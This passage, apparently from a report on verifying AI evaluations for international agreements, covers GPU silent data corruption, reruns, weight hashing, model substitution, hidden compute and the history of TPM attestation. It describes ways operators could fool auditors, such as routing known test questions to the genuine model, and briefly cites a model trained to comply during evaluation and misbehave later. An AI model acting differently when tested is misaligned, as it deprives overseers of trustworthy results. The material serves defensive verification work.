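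Each of these models trained entirely on a single faulty node, which makes the effects easier to see than in a run where one machine in a thousand is faulty. ByteDance's experience suggests that a large run can also suffer visibly. Its engineers started ten runs from the same saved state on the same cluster. Six showed sudden jumps in the loss, at different steps, and the others looked normal. Software bugs tend to recur at the same place, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

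Corruption matters here when it happens while T runs, because it gives a wrong score for a sound model. If Node 6 had corrupted M during training instead, T would correctly report that M was a bad model. If T asks 5,000 questions, one garbled answer moves the score by a negligible 0.02 points. A GPU that garbles one answer in 20 could lower the score by several points, because random errors are more likely to spoil a good answer than to repair a bad one. M would then look less capable than it is, which is the worse direction for an error in a test for dangerous capabilities. Meta also warns that corruption during use can get past privacy or integrity policies, which would affect a guardrail running on the same chip.

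### What error correction and health checks miss

Servers protect their memory with error-correcting codes, which add a few check bits to each piece of data. In the usual scheme, the hardware can repair one flipped bit and detect two. This deals well with data that changes while it is stored, but it can't detect a result that was wrong before it was stored. If a GPU computes 2 × 3 as 5, the memory stores 5 with check bits that match 5.

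Some arithmetic circuits have built-in checks, and Mitra and colleagues list errors from these among the signs of a bad chip, but much of the logic has no such checks. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU for three million simulator-hours to learn what patterns of wrong values they produce. Earlier studies had often injected artificial errors, which may differ from real ones.

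Zheng and colleagues found that none of the indicators operators normally watch, including error-correction counts, temperatures, clock speeds and status registers, distinguished defective GPUs from healthy ones. Adding a GPU health field to the attestation report would not help much, because a defective chip's readings would look normal.

The testing body could require the rival to run a diagnostic program just before T. In ByteDance's tests, the standard hardware tools caught 30 per cent of the defective GPUs, and a popular stress test caught 20 per cent. One reason is that a chip may fail at only one kind of arithmetic. Of four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication, three failed with ordinary 32-bit numbers, but all four were correct in the two 16-bit formats tested. A diagnostic is still worth running because it takes only a few minutes and would remove some of the worst machines,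 but passing it is weak evidence that a machine computes correctly.

### Running the work again

A better check is to repeat the work on other hardware and compare the results. This takes little extra work for T, since the rival can run it again in an enclave on a different GPU and the testing body gets a second signed report. The chip identifiers in the two reports show whether the GPU changed. A second run on the same GPU would be a poor check, because a defective GPU may repeat its mistake.

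The two sides should agree on the number of runs beforehand, so the rival cannot keep only the score it likes best. If the runs disagree, a third GPU can settle it, as ByteDance's system does when two copies of a job differ and there is no majority. They should compare individual answers, because two wrong answers can cancel out in a total. *Silent Data Corruption Protection through Efficient Task Replication* (2026) describes how such detail can save work. Its method records every task in two runs of a program, traces a difference in the final result back to the tasks that caused it, and redoes only those tasks.

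When a full repeat is too expensive, the testing body can check a sample. By the same arithmetic as for inspecting a batch of chips, repeating 200 of T's 5,000 questions would have an 87 per cent chance of exposing a GPU that garbled 1 per cent of the answers, but only a 4 per cent chance if it garbled a single answer. Missing one garbled answer hardly matters for an average score, but it could change the result of a test for whether M ever does something, such as giving working instructions for a weapon.

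Model developers use similar sampling during training. Meta repeats steps on spare "shadow" nodes at random points and halts if the results differ. Ma and colleagues propose a permanent spare that copies the work of one group of machines at each step. With 512 groups, the spare would take 512 steps on average to catch a machine that makes an error at every step, and it would have only a 1 in 512 chance of catching an isolated error.

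*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that recomputes the latest training step only when an update to the model looks suspicious. It worked well on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, with faults that the researchers injected. The method protects a developer against the most damaging errors, but an inspector checking whether the declared computation took place also cares about errors that don't make an update look suspicious.

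### Why two honest runs can disagree

All of this assumes that two sound GPUs give the same answer. By default they often don't, because computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of the operations affects the result. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. From right to left, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

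A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, which can finish in a different order on each run. Software may also choose a different program for the same operation, as the FlashInfer library does. With many machines, a change in the network can alter the order in which they add their results. When Zheng and colleagues ran the same training job on 64 and on 128 GPUs, the loss differed by more than the amount a faulty GPU changed it.

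In a language model, such a difference can grow. If two candidates for the next word are almost tied, a change in the last digit can reverse their order, and everything M writes afterwards may differ.

One way to deal with this is to set a tolerance and ignore smaller differences. A wider tolerance misses more faults, and a narrower one raises more false alarms. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports tests of one detector, using injected faults on two language models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The detector raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught 86 per cent of faults that altered 100,000 values on one model and 78 per cent on the other, but only 43 and 41 per cent of faults that altered ten values. One of ByteDance's GPUs produced errors below a thousandth, which a wide tolerance would hide. A dishonest operator who knows the tolerance can also make changes that stay within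 it.

The alternative is to remove the variation by having software fix the order of every sum, the choice of program for each operation and the pattern of communication between GPUs. Any difference between two runs then points to a fault. For T, the agreed image would have to fix these settings and the number of questions that the GPU handles at once. If M picks its words at random, the image must also fix the random-number algorithm and its starting state. According to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026), the same applies to records of AI agents' actions, where a signed report ties an output to a machine, but another party can reproduce that output only with an identical numerical setup.

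Estimates of the slowdown vary. ByteDance measured a change of less than 0.01 per cent in the time per training step. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports a slowdown of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for training a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, mostly from a step that T does not need because T only runs M. The paper also reports that current deterministic settings cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent when GPUs split single layers of a model between them, so a test of a very large model could be much slower.

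Exact agreement also needs GPUs of the same type, which conflicts with the earlier remedy for altered circuits, running T on chips from different makers. The testing body could run T on two GPUs of one type and compare the results bit for bit to find accidental faults. It could also run T on a GPU from another maker and compare the results within a tolerance to find a trojan that changes the score by more than rounding could.

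### Checksums and cryptographic proofs

Some checks cost less than a second run. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, and a product has a property that is easy to test. If A × B = C, then the column totals of A, multiplied by B, must equal the column totals of C. For example:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 | 5 6 | 19 22 |
| 3 4 | 7 8 | 43 50 |

The column totals of A are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by B gives 62 and 72, which are the column totals of C. If the GPU had returned 23 instead of 22, the second total would be 73, and the mismatch would reveal the error. Ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds its results, so the totals may differ slightly even when the product is correct. Ma and colleagues tried such a checksum on their faulty nodes, but it did not detect errors reliably, so they recommend recomputation. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized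 Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) avoids the problem by using models that compute in whole numbers, so the totals must match exactly. Its prototype also finds the row and column of the error. The checking circuits can be faulty too. T could use this method only if M runs in whole-number form.

A zero-knowledge proof, the alternative to enclaves described at the start, would expose a GPU miscalculation whatever its cause, because the prover could not then produce a valid proof. Existing proofs require extra computation, and they convert the model to exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proofs over the GPU's real rounded arithmetic for randomly chosen parts of a training run, with an overhead of a few per cent for the developer. Their design depends on the same deterministic settings as recomputation,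 and they estimate that a working prototype is about three years away.

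## Is the attested model the one that matters?

Suppose the rival has run T twice on different GPUs, the answers match, and the testing body accepts the score of 71. The final report ties that score to the hash of a weights file, but the rival chose the file. The testing body wanted to learn about M, the model that the rival offers to the public. It therefore needs to know three things:

- whether the file it tested was M
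- whether people who use the rival's service get M
- whether M is the rival's most capable model

The report from one enclave is evidence about the tested file. What users get, and what else the rival has, depends on other machines.

### How weights enter the evidence

The weights can be part of the software image, on a read-only disk whose top hash the launch measurement covers. The verifier then needs a reference value for an image that only someone with the weights can build. If M's weights are secret, the rival would have to build the image, and the testing body could not rebuild it to check for additions. Schnabl and colleagues also had a practical reason to keep the weights out. An Amazon Nitro enclave has no permanent storage and unpacks its image into memory, so it can need several times the image's size in memory.

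Attested code can instead hash the weights while loading them, as T does. The testing body then assumes that the code hashes the same weights the model uses, and that the hash covers everything that distinguishes one model from another.

In a third arrangement, the owner encrypts the weights, and a server releases the decryption key only to an enclave whose report has passed. Gloria Z lists this as a common feature of companies' private AI designs. It protects the owner's secrets, but the testing body could treat it as evidence of which model ran only by assuming that the key holder had encrypted just one model with that key. The rival could encrypt any file, so T still has to hash what it decrypts.

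Gloria Z warns that a badly specified hash can give two very different models the same identity, even if nobody breaks the hash function. This can happen when the hash leaves out how the numbers are arranged, perhaps to hide the model's architecture. Suppose a file contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the hash covers only those numbers in that order. Software that fills a two-by-two matrix row by row gets (1, 2) above (3, 4), but filling it column by column gives (1, 3) above (2, 4). Multiplied by the column (1, 0), the first matrix gives (1, 3) and the second (1, 2). The hash should therefore cover each matrix's name, shape, layout and number format as well as its contents.

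Hashing too early has a similar effect. If T hashes M at full precision and the inference engine then rounds the weights to save memory, the report identifies M even though the answers came from the rounded version. T should hash the weights in the form the GPU will use, or the image should fix the rounding method.

### What the hash leaves out

Even a well-specified hash of the weights covers only part of what determines a model's behaviour.

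| Not covered | How it can change the model |
|---|---|
| Adapter | Extra weights, added when the model loads, can give it new skills or remove its refusals |
| Quantisation | Rounding the weights makes the model cheaper to run and usually somewhat worse |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions can make the model refuse or accept whole classes of request |
| Tools | Web search or the ability to run code can let the model do tasks that it would fail alone |
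| Sampling settings | These control how random the choice of words is and how long an answer can be |
| Training data and method | These shaped the weights, but nobody can read them off the hash |

An adapter is easy to overlook because it is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a typical adapter might be two 4,096 by 16 matrices, which together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the original matrix's 16.8 million.

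System prompts can mislead an auditor more directly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that a system prompt beginning "You are LLaMA" made three models from other developers much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

The testing body can replace the model hash with a hash that covers the weights, adapters, number format, system prompt, list of tools and sampling settings. It should also ask for the configuration that users get. If T runs M without tools but the public version can search the web and run code, a score of 71 on a test of dangerous capabilities may be too low for the public version.

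No hash can show that a model behaves the same way in use as in a test. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to comply during evaluation and misbehave later. Such a model's evaluation score would be misleading even if the tested and deployed files were identical.

### From the test to the user

The attestable audits of Schnabl and colleagues go further than T because they connect the test to later use. The design has three stages:

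1. In an optional preparation stage, an enclave receives the encrypted model, makes a smaller, quantised copy, and signs a statement that links the hashes of the two.
2. The audit runs much like T, but in a sandbox, a restricted environment that stops malicious code in the model or the test from interfering with the rest of the enclave. The enclave then publishes the result.
3. When a user connects, another enclave includes the earlier signed statements in its own attestation. The provider loads a model, and the enclave shuts down if the model's hash does not match the audited one. Each user session gets a fresh enclave, so that no prompts carry over.

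According to the paper's text, the audit's signed statement binds the result to the model and the test, but the pseudocode signs only the hashes of the model and the test and publishes the result separately. Anyone who builds the system has to include the result in what the chip signs, or a provider could attach a different result.

The prototype ran its Llama model at 4 bits on ordinary processors. The comparison with a GPU used the same model at 16 bits:

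| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 4 CPU cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10 per cent but more than doubled the price, because it needed a larger rented machine. The paper's headline figure, quoted earlier, is 21.7 times the cost of GPU inference, but the paper's measurements show that this is the cost of the unprotected processor (2.61 ÷ 0.12). The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU (5.80 ÷ 0.12).

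Most of this cost comes from using a CPU. Asad and Grunseid measured small overheads on confidential GPUs, so a provider could plausibly serve all its users from enclaves.

Attestable audits can show that a particular file was tested and that the answers in a given session came from that file, but not whether the provider has a more capable model.

The preparation stage also lets a provider have the quantised copy audited and then deploy the full model. The signed statement proves that the copy was made from the full model, but not that the two would get the same score. In the table, the full model answered 58.9 per cent of the knowledge questions correctly and the quantised one 51.4 per cent, though a difference in context size may account for part of the gap. Under a rule that restricted models scoring above 55 per cent, the audited copy would be exempt but the deployed model would not.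 For a test of dangerous capabilities, the testing body should insist on testing the version that the rival will deploy. Providers had a reason to have a smaller copy audited when models were larger, but that reason is weaker now that several GPUs can work together in confidential mode.

### Do users get M?

Providers have a motive to substitute a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to well-known models. It tested 24, of which 11 failed a check of whether their answers matched the claimed model and another three deviated substantially. These were unofficial resellers, so the figures are weak evidence about the original developers. Cai and colleagues note that providers may also substitute models for harmless reasons, for example when the advertised version is overloaded and they send requests to another.

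Outsiders have trouble detecting a subtle model substitution from the answers alone. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish full-precision models from their quantised versions, and the classifiers were right 49 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Earlier work with the same method reached about 98 per cent when the two models came from different families. A dishonest provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

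Attestation for each session avoids this guesswork if users check the reports. Suppose a provider answers 1 per cent of a million sessions with a substitute, and one user in 1,000 verifies the report. If the provider cannot tell who will check, users will catch about ten of the 10,000 substituted sessions, and the chance that they catch none is less than 0.01 per cent. But a client has to request a report to check it, and a provider that sees which clients do so can serve the substitute only to the others without being caught. The check therefore has to be built into the software that all users run.

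T has the same weakness on a larger scale, since the rival can load M into the enclave for the test and answer the public from other machines. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a similar weakness in an earlier scheme, where the auditor requested evidence about the model's internal state after an answer had gone out. A provider could serve users from a substitute and run the advertised model only to satisfy the auditor. The paper proposes that the provider commit to a record of the model's internal activity for each answer before anyone asks to see it.

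Unlike a reseller that cuts costs by serving a weaker model, a rival in a treaty might submit a weak model to a test of dangerous capabilities and give users, or its own army, a stronger one.

### How the weights were made

To learn how the rival trained M, the testing body could ask for attested training. Aguirre and Millet describe AICert, a prototype by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the security start-up Mithril Security. A Trusted Platform Module measures the machine's software, then binds the training code, configuration and data to the resulting weights. Anyone with the data can hash it and check the hash against the record.

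AICert covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and uses publicly available data on Microsoft's cloud. When the two organisations published it in July 2024, no third party had audited it. They say that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list the detection of poisoned data and models as a limitation the project has yet to address. The second statement is more accurate, because poisoned data also produces a valid hash.

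Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, which would cover more. An AI chip would sign a record of each job: a training run with its code and data, a set of outputs with the model and inputs that produced them, or a test result. The developer would declare where in memory the weights and data are, and approved system software on the chip would check the declaration or log enough for an inspector to check it later. This relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and on nobody being able to disable secure boot without leaving evidence.

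A truthful certificate can still describe a sham. Baker and colleagues give the example of a "training" program that overwrites the model's weights with finished ones hidden in its training data. The code and data would match the certificate, although the real training took place elsewhere. They propose accepting only programs with the usual structure of training, in which each step obeys

new weights = old weights + u(all gradients so far)

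where u is a short, simple function and the gradients come from the model's errors on the data. A program that copies finished weights out of its data does not have this form. They think an attacker could still hide something in the code that computes the errors, so inspectors would have to concentrate their scrutiny there.

### Certificates that nobody can withhold

A certificate for M's training run is evidence about that run, but the rival could train a stronger model in another run and discard the other run's certificate. Some rules would depend on no such model existing. For example, one rule that Baker and colleagues consider for sharing the benefits of AI between countries requires that the shared model "outperforms the developer's other models". An inspector can verify this by comparing M with the rival's other models, but only if the rival has declared them all.

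They therefore want certificates that a developer cannot delete or hold back, and suggest four ways to achieve this:

- **A count in secure storage.** Each chip keeps a count of the certificates it has made, in storage that can only count upwards. If the count is 412 and the developer submits 411, one is missing.
- **Secure memory.** A chip that stays switched on keeps its certificates in memory. The inspector gives it a password at startup, and the chip can return the password later only if it has kept its power.
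- **Compute accounting.** Each certificate records the chip-hours it used. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours, so certificates that add up to 700,000 leave 20,000 to explain.
- **Offline licensing.** Chips send in their certificates periodically and lose some of their functions if no confirmation comes back.

A developer could try to get around all four by mixing approved chips with others that log nothing. The proposed defence is for the approved chips to check one another's credentials, or for the main processor to list every chip in the cluster.

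Several parts of this plan do not exist yet. The system software would have to recognise weights and data even if a developer disguised them, which Baker and colleagues consider an open problem. They also say a secure version might require replacing millions of chips.

### One per cent of a data centre

Without such certificates, the host can run something else beside the attested job. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor can start a second confidential virtual machine that uses a different model or skips all monitoring. The two machines are isolated, so the one running the agreed software cannot detect the other, and its report is the same whether or not the other exists. The host can also leave some chips out of confidential mode.

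Gloria Z works out how much this could matter for a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator declares 99 per cent of the capacity and hides 1 per cent, the hidden part does

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations a second

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed a treaty with a "strict threshold" of 10²⁴ operations. The hidden part would reach it in 10⁷ seconds. She rounds this to about 100 days, and the exact figure is 116. The result depends heavily on the size of the site and the share that goes undeclared:

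| Undeclared share | 10,000 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,157 days | 116 days |
| 1% | 116 days | 12 days |
| 5% | 23 days | 2 days |

She calls the estimate very rough. It assumes that the hidden chips work at full speed without interruption. If they averaged 40 per cent of full speed, 1 per cent of the smaller site's chips would need 289 days. But that 1 per cent is only 100 GPUs, which fit in 13 eight-GPU servers.

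How much this matters depends on the rule. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme to detect the use of thousands of chips over several months. At the same speed, 2,000 GPUs would do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, or 16 times the strict threshold. A scheme built for violations of that size could miss a hidden 1 per cent.

### Accounting for the rest

The most direct reply is to require every chip to attest. Inspectors would need an inventory of each GPU's identifier to notice a missing report. One report a day would not be enough, because a GPU could finish T at 17:00 and a hidden virtual machine could then use it until the next morning. The agreed software has to stay in place the whole time, which the password in memory and the counters are meant to ensure. All of this depends on the chips' signing keys and secure boot being sound.

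Memory challenges check what is in a GPU's memory without relying on the GPU's signature. An inspector asks for a quick computation with M's weights, and a GPU can't answer in time unless they are already in its fast memory. If M takes up 60 gigabytes and the connection to the GPU carries 50 gigabytes a second, reloading M takes over a second, so a deadline of a tenth of a second would expose the swap. Baker and colleagues suggest a variant in which the inspector fills most of a cluster's memory with chosen data and asks for it back. Either check shows what is in memory at that moment. The rival could still use M for an undeclared purpose, or load a small adapter into the remaining memory.

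Power meters can show how hard the chips are working, but converting that into operations is difficult. According to Baker and colleagues, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves ranges from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. In one of their methods, the inspector estimates the highest share that an efficient job could reach and calculates

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (theoretical operations per chip-hour × that share)

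Suppose the 10,000 GPUs run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares 10²⁵ operations. The declared work accounts for 96 per cent of the time if the inspector assumes a share of 40 per cent, but 92 per cent if the inspector assumes 42. A two-point error in the assumption therefore changes the result by more than the 1 per cent the inspector is looking for.

Network monitoring can help because a hidden training run on many servers has to move data between them. Taps on the cables between servers would record around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect inspectors to take random samples. Confidential mode makes this harder because the traffic may be encrypted. Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing some of the keys to closely supervised chips, or leaving confidential mode off in regular operation.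 A developer might then have to give up some of the secrecy that made enclaves attractive.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that doesn't rely on trusted chips. Simple devices record the data centre's network traffic and give the inspector only hashes of it, while the operator keeps the data. The inspector later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to feed the matching data into an isolated computer that reports only whether the data follows the rules. Guards and cameras watch the site, and inspectors check the wiring.

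Random sampling works better on such a record than on the operator's own declarations. If 1 per cent of the recorded intervals contain hidden work, 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one. Three hundred checks of declared jobs would find none, because the operator would not declare hidden work. The 95 per cent figure assumes that the taps capture all the relevant traffic and that the isolated computer recognises hidden work, but a job confined to a single server might never cross a tapped cable. Cankaya also points out that a hash mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a flipped bit, so the parties need to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

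None of these checks covers chips at a site that inspectors do not know about. Finding those chips takes sales and shipping records, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Offline licensing would limit what the chips could do, but only if they were built with the feature and only as long as their owner could not disable it.

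## What did two decades of TPM attestation show?

In the early 2000s, long before anyone proposed remote attestation for AI data centres, PC makers began building the means for it into ordinary computers with the Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a small security chip on the motherboard. The chip generates keys, keeps the private ones inside, and stores hashes in registers, most of which software can change only through the extend operation or by restarting the machine. On request, it signs the register values together with a nonce. A TPM records what the machine loaded, but it does not shield running software as an enclave does.

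The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, publishes the TPM specification. *Attestation in Trusted Computing* (Lee-Thorp, 2010) describes three stages that early advocates expected. TPMs would first protect encryption keys, then release a key only when the machine was in an approved state, and eventually let organisations open their systems to one another while remaining confident that everyone used the data as intended. The last stage depends on remote attestation and resembles what people now propose for AI verification. Lee-Thorp concluded that attestation fell short of its goals.

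### Hashing a whole Linux machine

The Trusted Computing Group's design measured a PC only as far as the program that starts the operating system. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues (2004) extended the measurements to applications in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture*. Their architecture, usually called IMA, modifies the Linux kernel to hash each program, library and kernel module before it runs, add the hash to a list, and extend a TPM register with it. A verifier checks the list against the signed register, as it would an event log from Intel TDX.

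IMA's developers tested it by attacking a healthy machine with a rootkit, a set of tools that hides an intruder. Before the attack, IMA's list had one entry for syslogd, the program that records system events. Afterwards, it had a second syslogd entry with a different hash, and the intruder could not delete either entry without causing a mismatch with the TPM.

IMA was also fast. More than 99.9 per cent of checks involved an unchanged file and added 0.08 microseconds each. A new file took about 5 milliseconds, mostly because of the TPM, so the 500 or so entries on a researcher's workstation took less than three seconds in total. A typical web server had about 250 entries.

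Sailer and colleagues also considered a machine that passes a check, is taken over by an intruder, does some work, and restarts into a clean state before the next check. Their remedy was to add the value of a TPM counter, which can only increase, to the list at each start. In the exchange over T and M, keeping the private key in the virtual machine's memory has the same effect, because a restarted machine loses the key and can't decrypt the testing body's questions.

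The verifier's task is much harder. Sailer and colleagues assumed that the verifier could decide which hashes to trust, from its own list or from one signed by a third party. But an unknown hash may belong to a new version, an unfamiliar program or malware. Suppose the verifier's list covers 99.9 per cent of the legitimate files that people run, and each PC loads 500 files. The chance that it recognises every file on an honest PC is

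0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61 per cent

It would then have to reject 39 per cent of honest PCs or let unknown files through.

Checking only the final register value would be impractical. If 30 of the 500 files each have three acceptable versions, there are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, acceptable combinations, even before counting the different orders in which the files might load. With the full list, the verifier needs to know only 560 hashes, but somebody still has to review each new version. Lee-Thorp says the frequent patching of modern systems leads to a "combinatorial explosion" of configurations.

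A verifier that knew every hash still could not determine everything about a machine's state. Lee-Thorp describes two copies of the same remote-login program, one started with a safe configuration file and the other with a malicious one. Even if both files appear in the list, the verifier cannot tell which copy is using which file. Sailer and colleagues add that some data, such as a web shop's database of orders, has no predictable correct hash.

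One response was to measure less code. Newer Intel and AMD processors can start a fresh chain of measurements from a small loader without restarting the machine, which can reduce the list to two entries. Researchers also proposed having a hypervisor attest to the operating system above it, which would produce less detailed reports that people could interpret. Lee-Thorp thought designers would have to restructure applications so that less code needed to be trusted. Confidential virtual machines partly achieve this by removing the host's operating system from the trusted computing base.

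### Attesting properties or behaviour

Verifiers mostly care what a machine will do, and the exact files matter to them only as evidence of that. In 2004, Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, proposed attesting properties, such as strict separation between programs or compliance with privacy law. A trusted third party would examine a configuration S and sign a certificate that S has property P. The argument is then:

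TPM signs (S, nonce) and third party certifies (S, P) ⇒ the machine has property P

In one version, the machine uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that both signatures are valid and concern the same S. A bank could learn that a customer's PC keeps its programs apart without learning which operating system it runs.

In this design, the third party takes over judging configurations. It has to certify every acceptable combination of versions, or have some reason to believe that mixing versions preserves the property. Hiding S from the verifier also makes it harder to withdraw a certificate when someone finds a bug in S. Sadeghi and Stüble suggested certificates with short lifetimes but called this unsatisfying. They also acknowledged that determining which properties a configuration has is difficult, if not impossible, in practice, and that even the content companies that wanted such guarantees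 could not formally specify them.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz proposed semantic attestation in the same year. It relies on a language virtual machine, the kind of program that runs Java code. The verifier checks the hash of this virtual machine, which examines or monitors the application and reports on its behaviour, such as whether it opens network connections. Bechtold (2005), in *Property-based Remote Attestation*, notes that both proposals aimed to avoid revealing a machine's detailed configuration.

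Semantic attestation suits programs written for such a virtual machine, but most of an ordinary PC's software runs directly on the processor. The verifier must also trust the language virtual machine and the operating system beneath it, so the problem of hashes remains for those two layers. Lee-Thorp wrote that attempts to fix attestation's shortcomings had "promised much and delivered little".

The idea of attesting properties has returned in AI verification. Imamura's audit enclave acts as the trusted third party by certifying that source code with a given hash received a given verdict. T is narrower still because it measures one property of M and signs the result, so nobody has to certify every configuration in advance.

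### Certified chips with recoverable keys

Verifiers who cannot inspect a TPM usually rely on certification, in which an independent laboratory evaluates the chip against a published standard. Two well-known failures show that this evaluation can miss serious flaws.

In 2017, a team led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a software library by the chip maker Infineon. Affected chips generated RSA key pairs in which an attacker could compute the private key from the public key. For a 2,048-bit key, this took at most about 140 years of processor time, or less than two months on a thousand processors. The chips had been certified under two leading schemes, the international Common Criteria and the US government's FIPS 140-2. TPMs, smart cards and roughly 750,000 Estonian identity cards used the library, and Estonia suspended the identity cards' certificates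 that November.

TPM-Fail, a 2020 security conference paper, describes how researchers recovered private signing keys from Intel's firmware TPM and from a separate STMicroelectronics chip that had a Common Criteria certificate. Recovering a key from Intel's TPM took them 4 to 20 minutes, and in one case they recovered a server's key over a network in about five hours.

An attacker who recovered an attestation key in either of these ways could forge the TPM's reports. Both flaws could be fixed with new firmware, new keys or replacement chips, but only after outsiders found them. ROCA had been in products since at least 2012.

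Certification still helps, because a laboratory can catch many mistakes and a maker that expects an evaluation has reason to be careful. We can't tell from two failures how often certified chips fail, since nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. The earlier estimate that 10,000 chips had a 63 per cent chance of at least one leaked key assumed that leaks are independent. ROCA shows that they may not be, because a flaw in a common library can expose the keys of every chip that uses it at once. A treaty that required one certified model everywhere would increase this risk.

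### The controversy over Palladium

Microsoft announced a project called Palladium in 2002 and soon renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. It would have divided a PC into an ordinary part running Windows and a protected part with its own small kernel, backed by a TPM. Programs in the protected part could have proved to a remote company what they were.

Critics feared that companies would use this power against the PC's owner. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, warned that software and media companies could decide what people ran on their own machines, and Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing". Sadeghi and Stüble considered most of the complaints speculative but took the threat to competition seriously. A film service could refuse to serve any PC that ran Linux. A TPM can also seal data, encrypting it so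 that only a machine in a chosen state can read it, and a software company could use this to stop OpenOffice from opening Word documents. Many banks and websites already supported only one operating system or browser, but a determined user could often get round that, which attestation would have made much harder. Stanford CIS (2005) described sealing as a way to lock consumers into particular vendors.

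Sailer and colleagues pointed out that the attesting machine has full control over the release of its measurements, so defenders could reply that nobody had to attest. But that control gives customers little choice if every large service refuses those who decline.

TPM attestation also drew complaints about privacy, because each TPM has a unique key and websites that saw it could track a person from one site to another. In the original design, a certification authority issued pseudonymous keys to each TPM, but the authority could link the pseudonyms. TPM version 1.2, from 2003, added Direct Anonymous Attestation, in which an issuer checks a TPM once and gives it a credential. The TPM can then prove in zero knowledge that it has a valid credential without revealing which one, so neither the issuer nor a website can normally tell which TPM signed.

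This answered the complaint about identity, but the report still showed the machine's configuration, so a service could refuse machines running Linux. Anonymity would be a drawback for a treaty, because inspectors need to know which chip signed a report to detect a relay to another machine (the cuckoo attack) or a chip missing from the inventory.

Microsoft never released Palladium as planned. The best-known part that reached customers was BitLocker, the disk encryption introduced with Windows Vista.

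### Disks, fleets and phones

BitLocker can seal a disk's key to the state of the machine at startup. If someone changes the startup software, the TPM does not release the key and Windows requires a recovery key. This uses the same measurements as remote attestation, but no remote party checks them. Sadeghi and Stüble had warned that sealing would make data inaccessible after every patch. BitLocker's recovery key lessens this problem, and on many newer PCs the disk's key depends on which signing keys the machine accepts at startup, so a normally signed update need not trigger recovery. In effect, the machine checks one property, that an accepted company signed the software.

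BitLocker protects well against a thief who removes the disk, but less well against a skilled thief who has the whole laptop. On some laptops with a separate TPM and no startup PIN, researchers have read the disk's key from the wires between the TPM and the processor.

Keylime, an open-source system that began at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, uses remote attestation to monitor an organisation's servers. It repeatedly requests signed TPM register values and IMA lists from the servers, compares them with the organisation's approved values, and can cut off a server that fails. The number of legitimate configurations is manageable because the organisation chooses the software itself and can add the hashes for an update to the approved list before installing it.

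Android key attestation, used on phones, is the most widespread form of enclave attestation, according to Niemi, Sovio and Ekberg in *Towards Interoperable Enclave Attestation*. It lets an app's server check that a cryptographic key exists only inside a protected area of the phone's processor. The phone can also report whether it started an operating system signed by its maker. The maker controls which systems it signs, so the server doesn't have to judge hundreds of files.

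Some of the fears about Palladium have also come true on phones. Google lets app developers check whether a phone runs a certified version of Android, and some banking apps refuse to work on phones that fail the check, including those whose owners installed another operating system.

The phone's owner can also be the adversary, for example when a film service wants to prevent copying. People have used attestation keys leaked from some phones to make other phones pass the checks. Google revokes leaked keys. A film service can tolerate these leaks because each key is worth little and revocation eventually stops its use.

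The table compares these uses with the exchange over T and M.

| | BitLocker | Keylime | Android phones | T and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the accepted software | Owner and Microsoft | Owner of the servers | Phone maker and Google | Testing body and rival |
| Accepted software | Signed startup software | A few images | Signed systems | One image |
| Who has the hardware | Owner, or a thief | Owner | User | Rival |
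| What a successful attack gains | One disk | One server's access | Access to some apps and films | A false test result |

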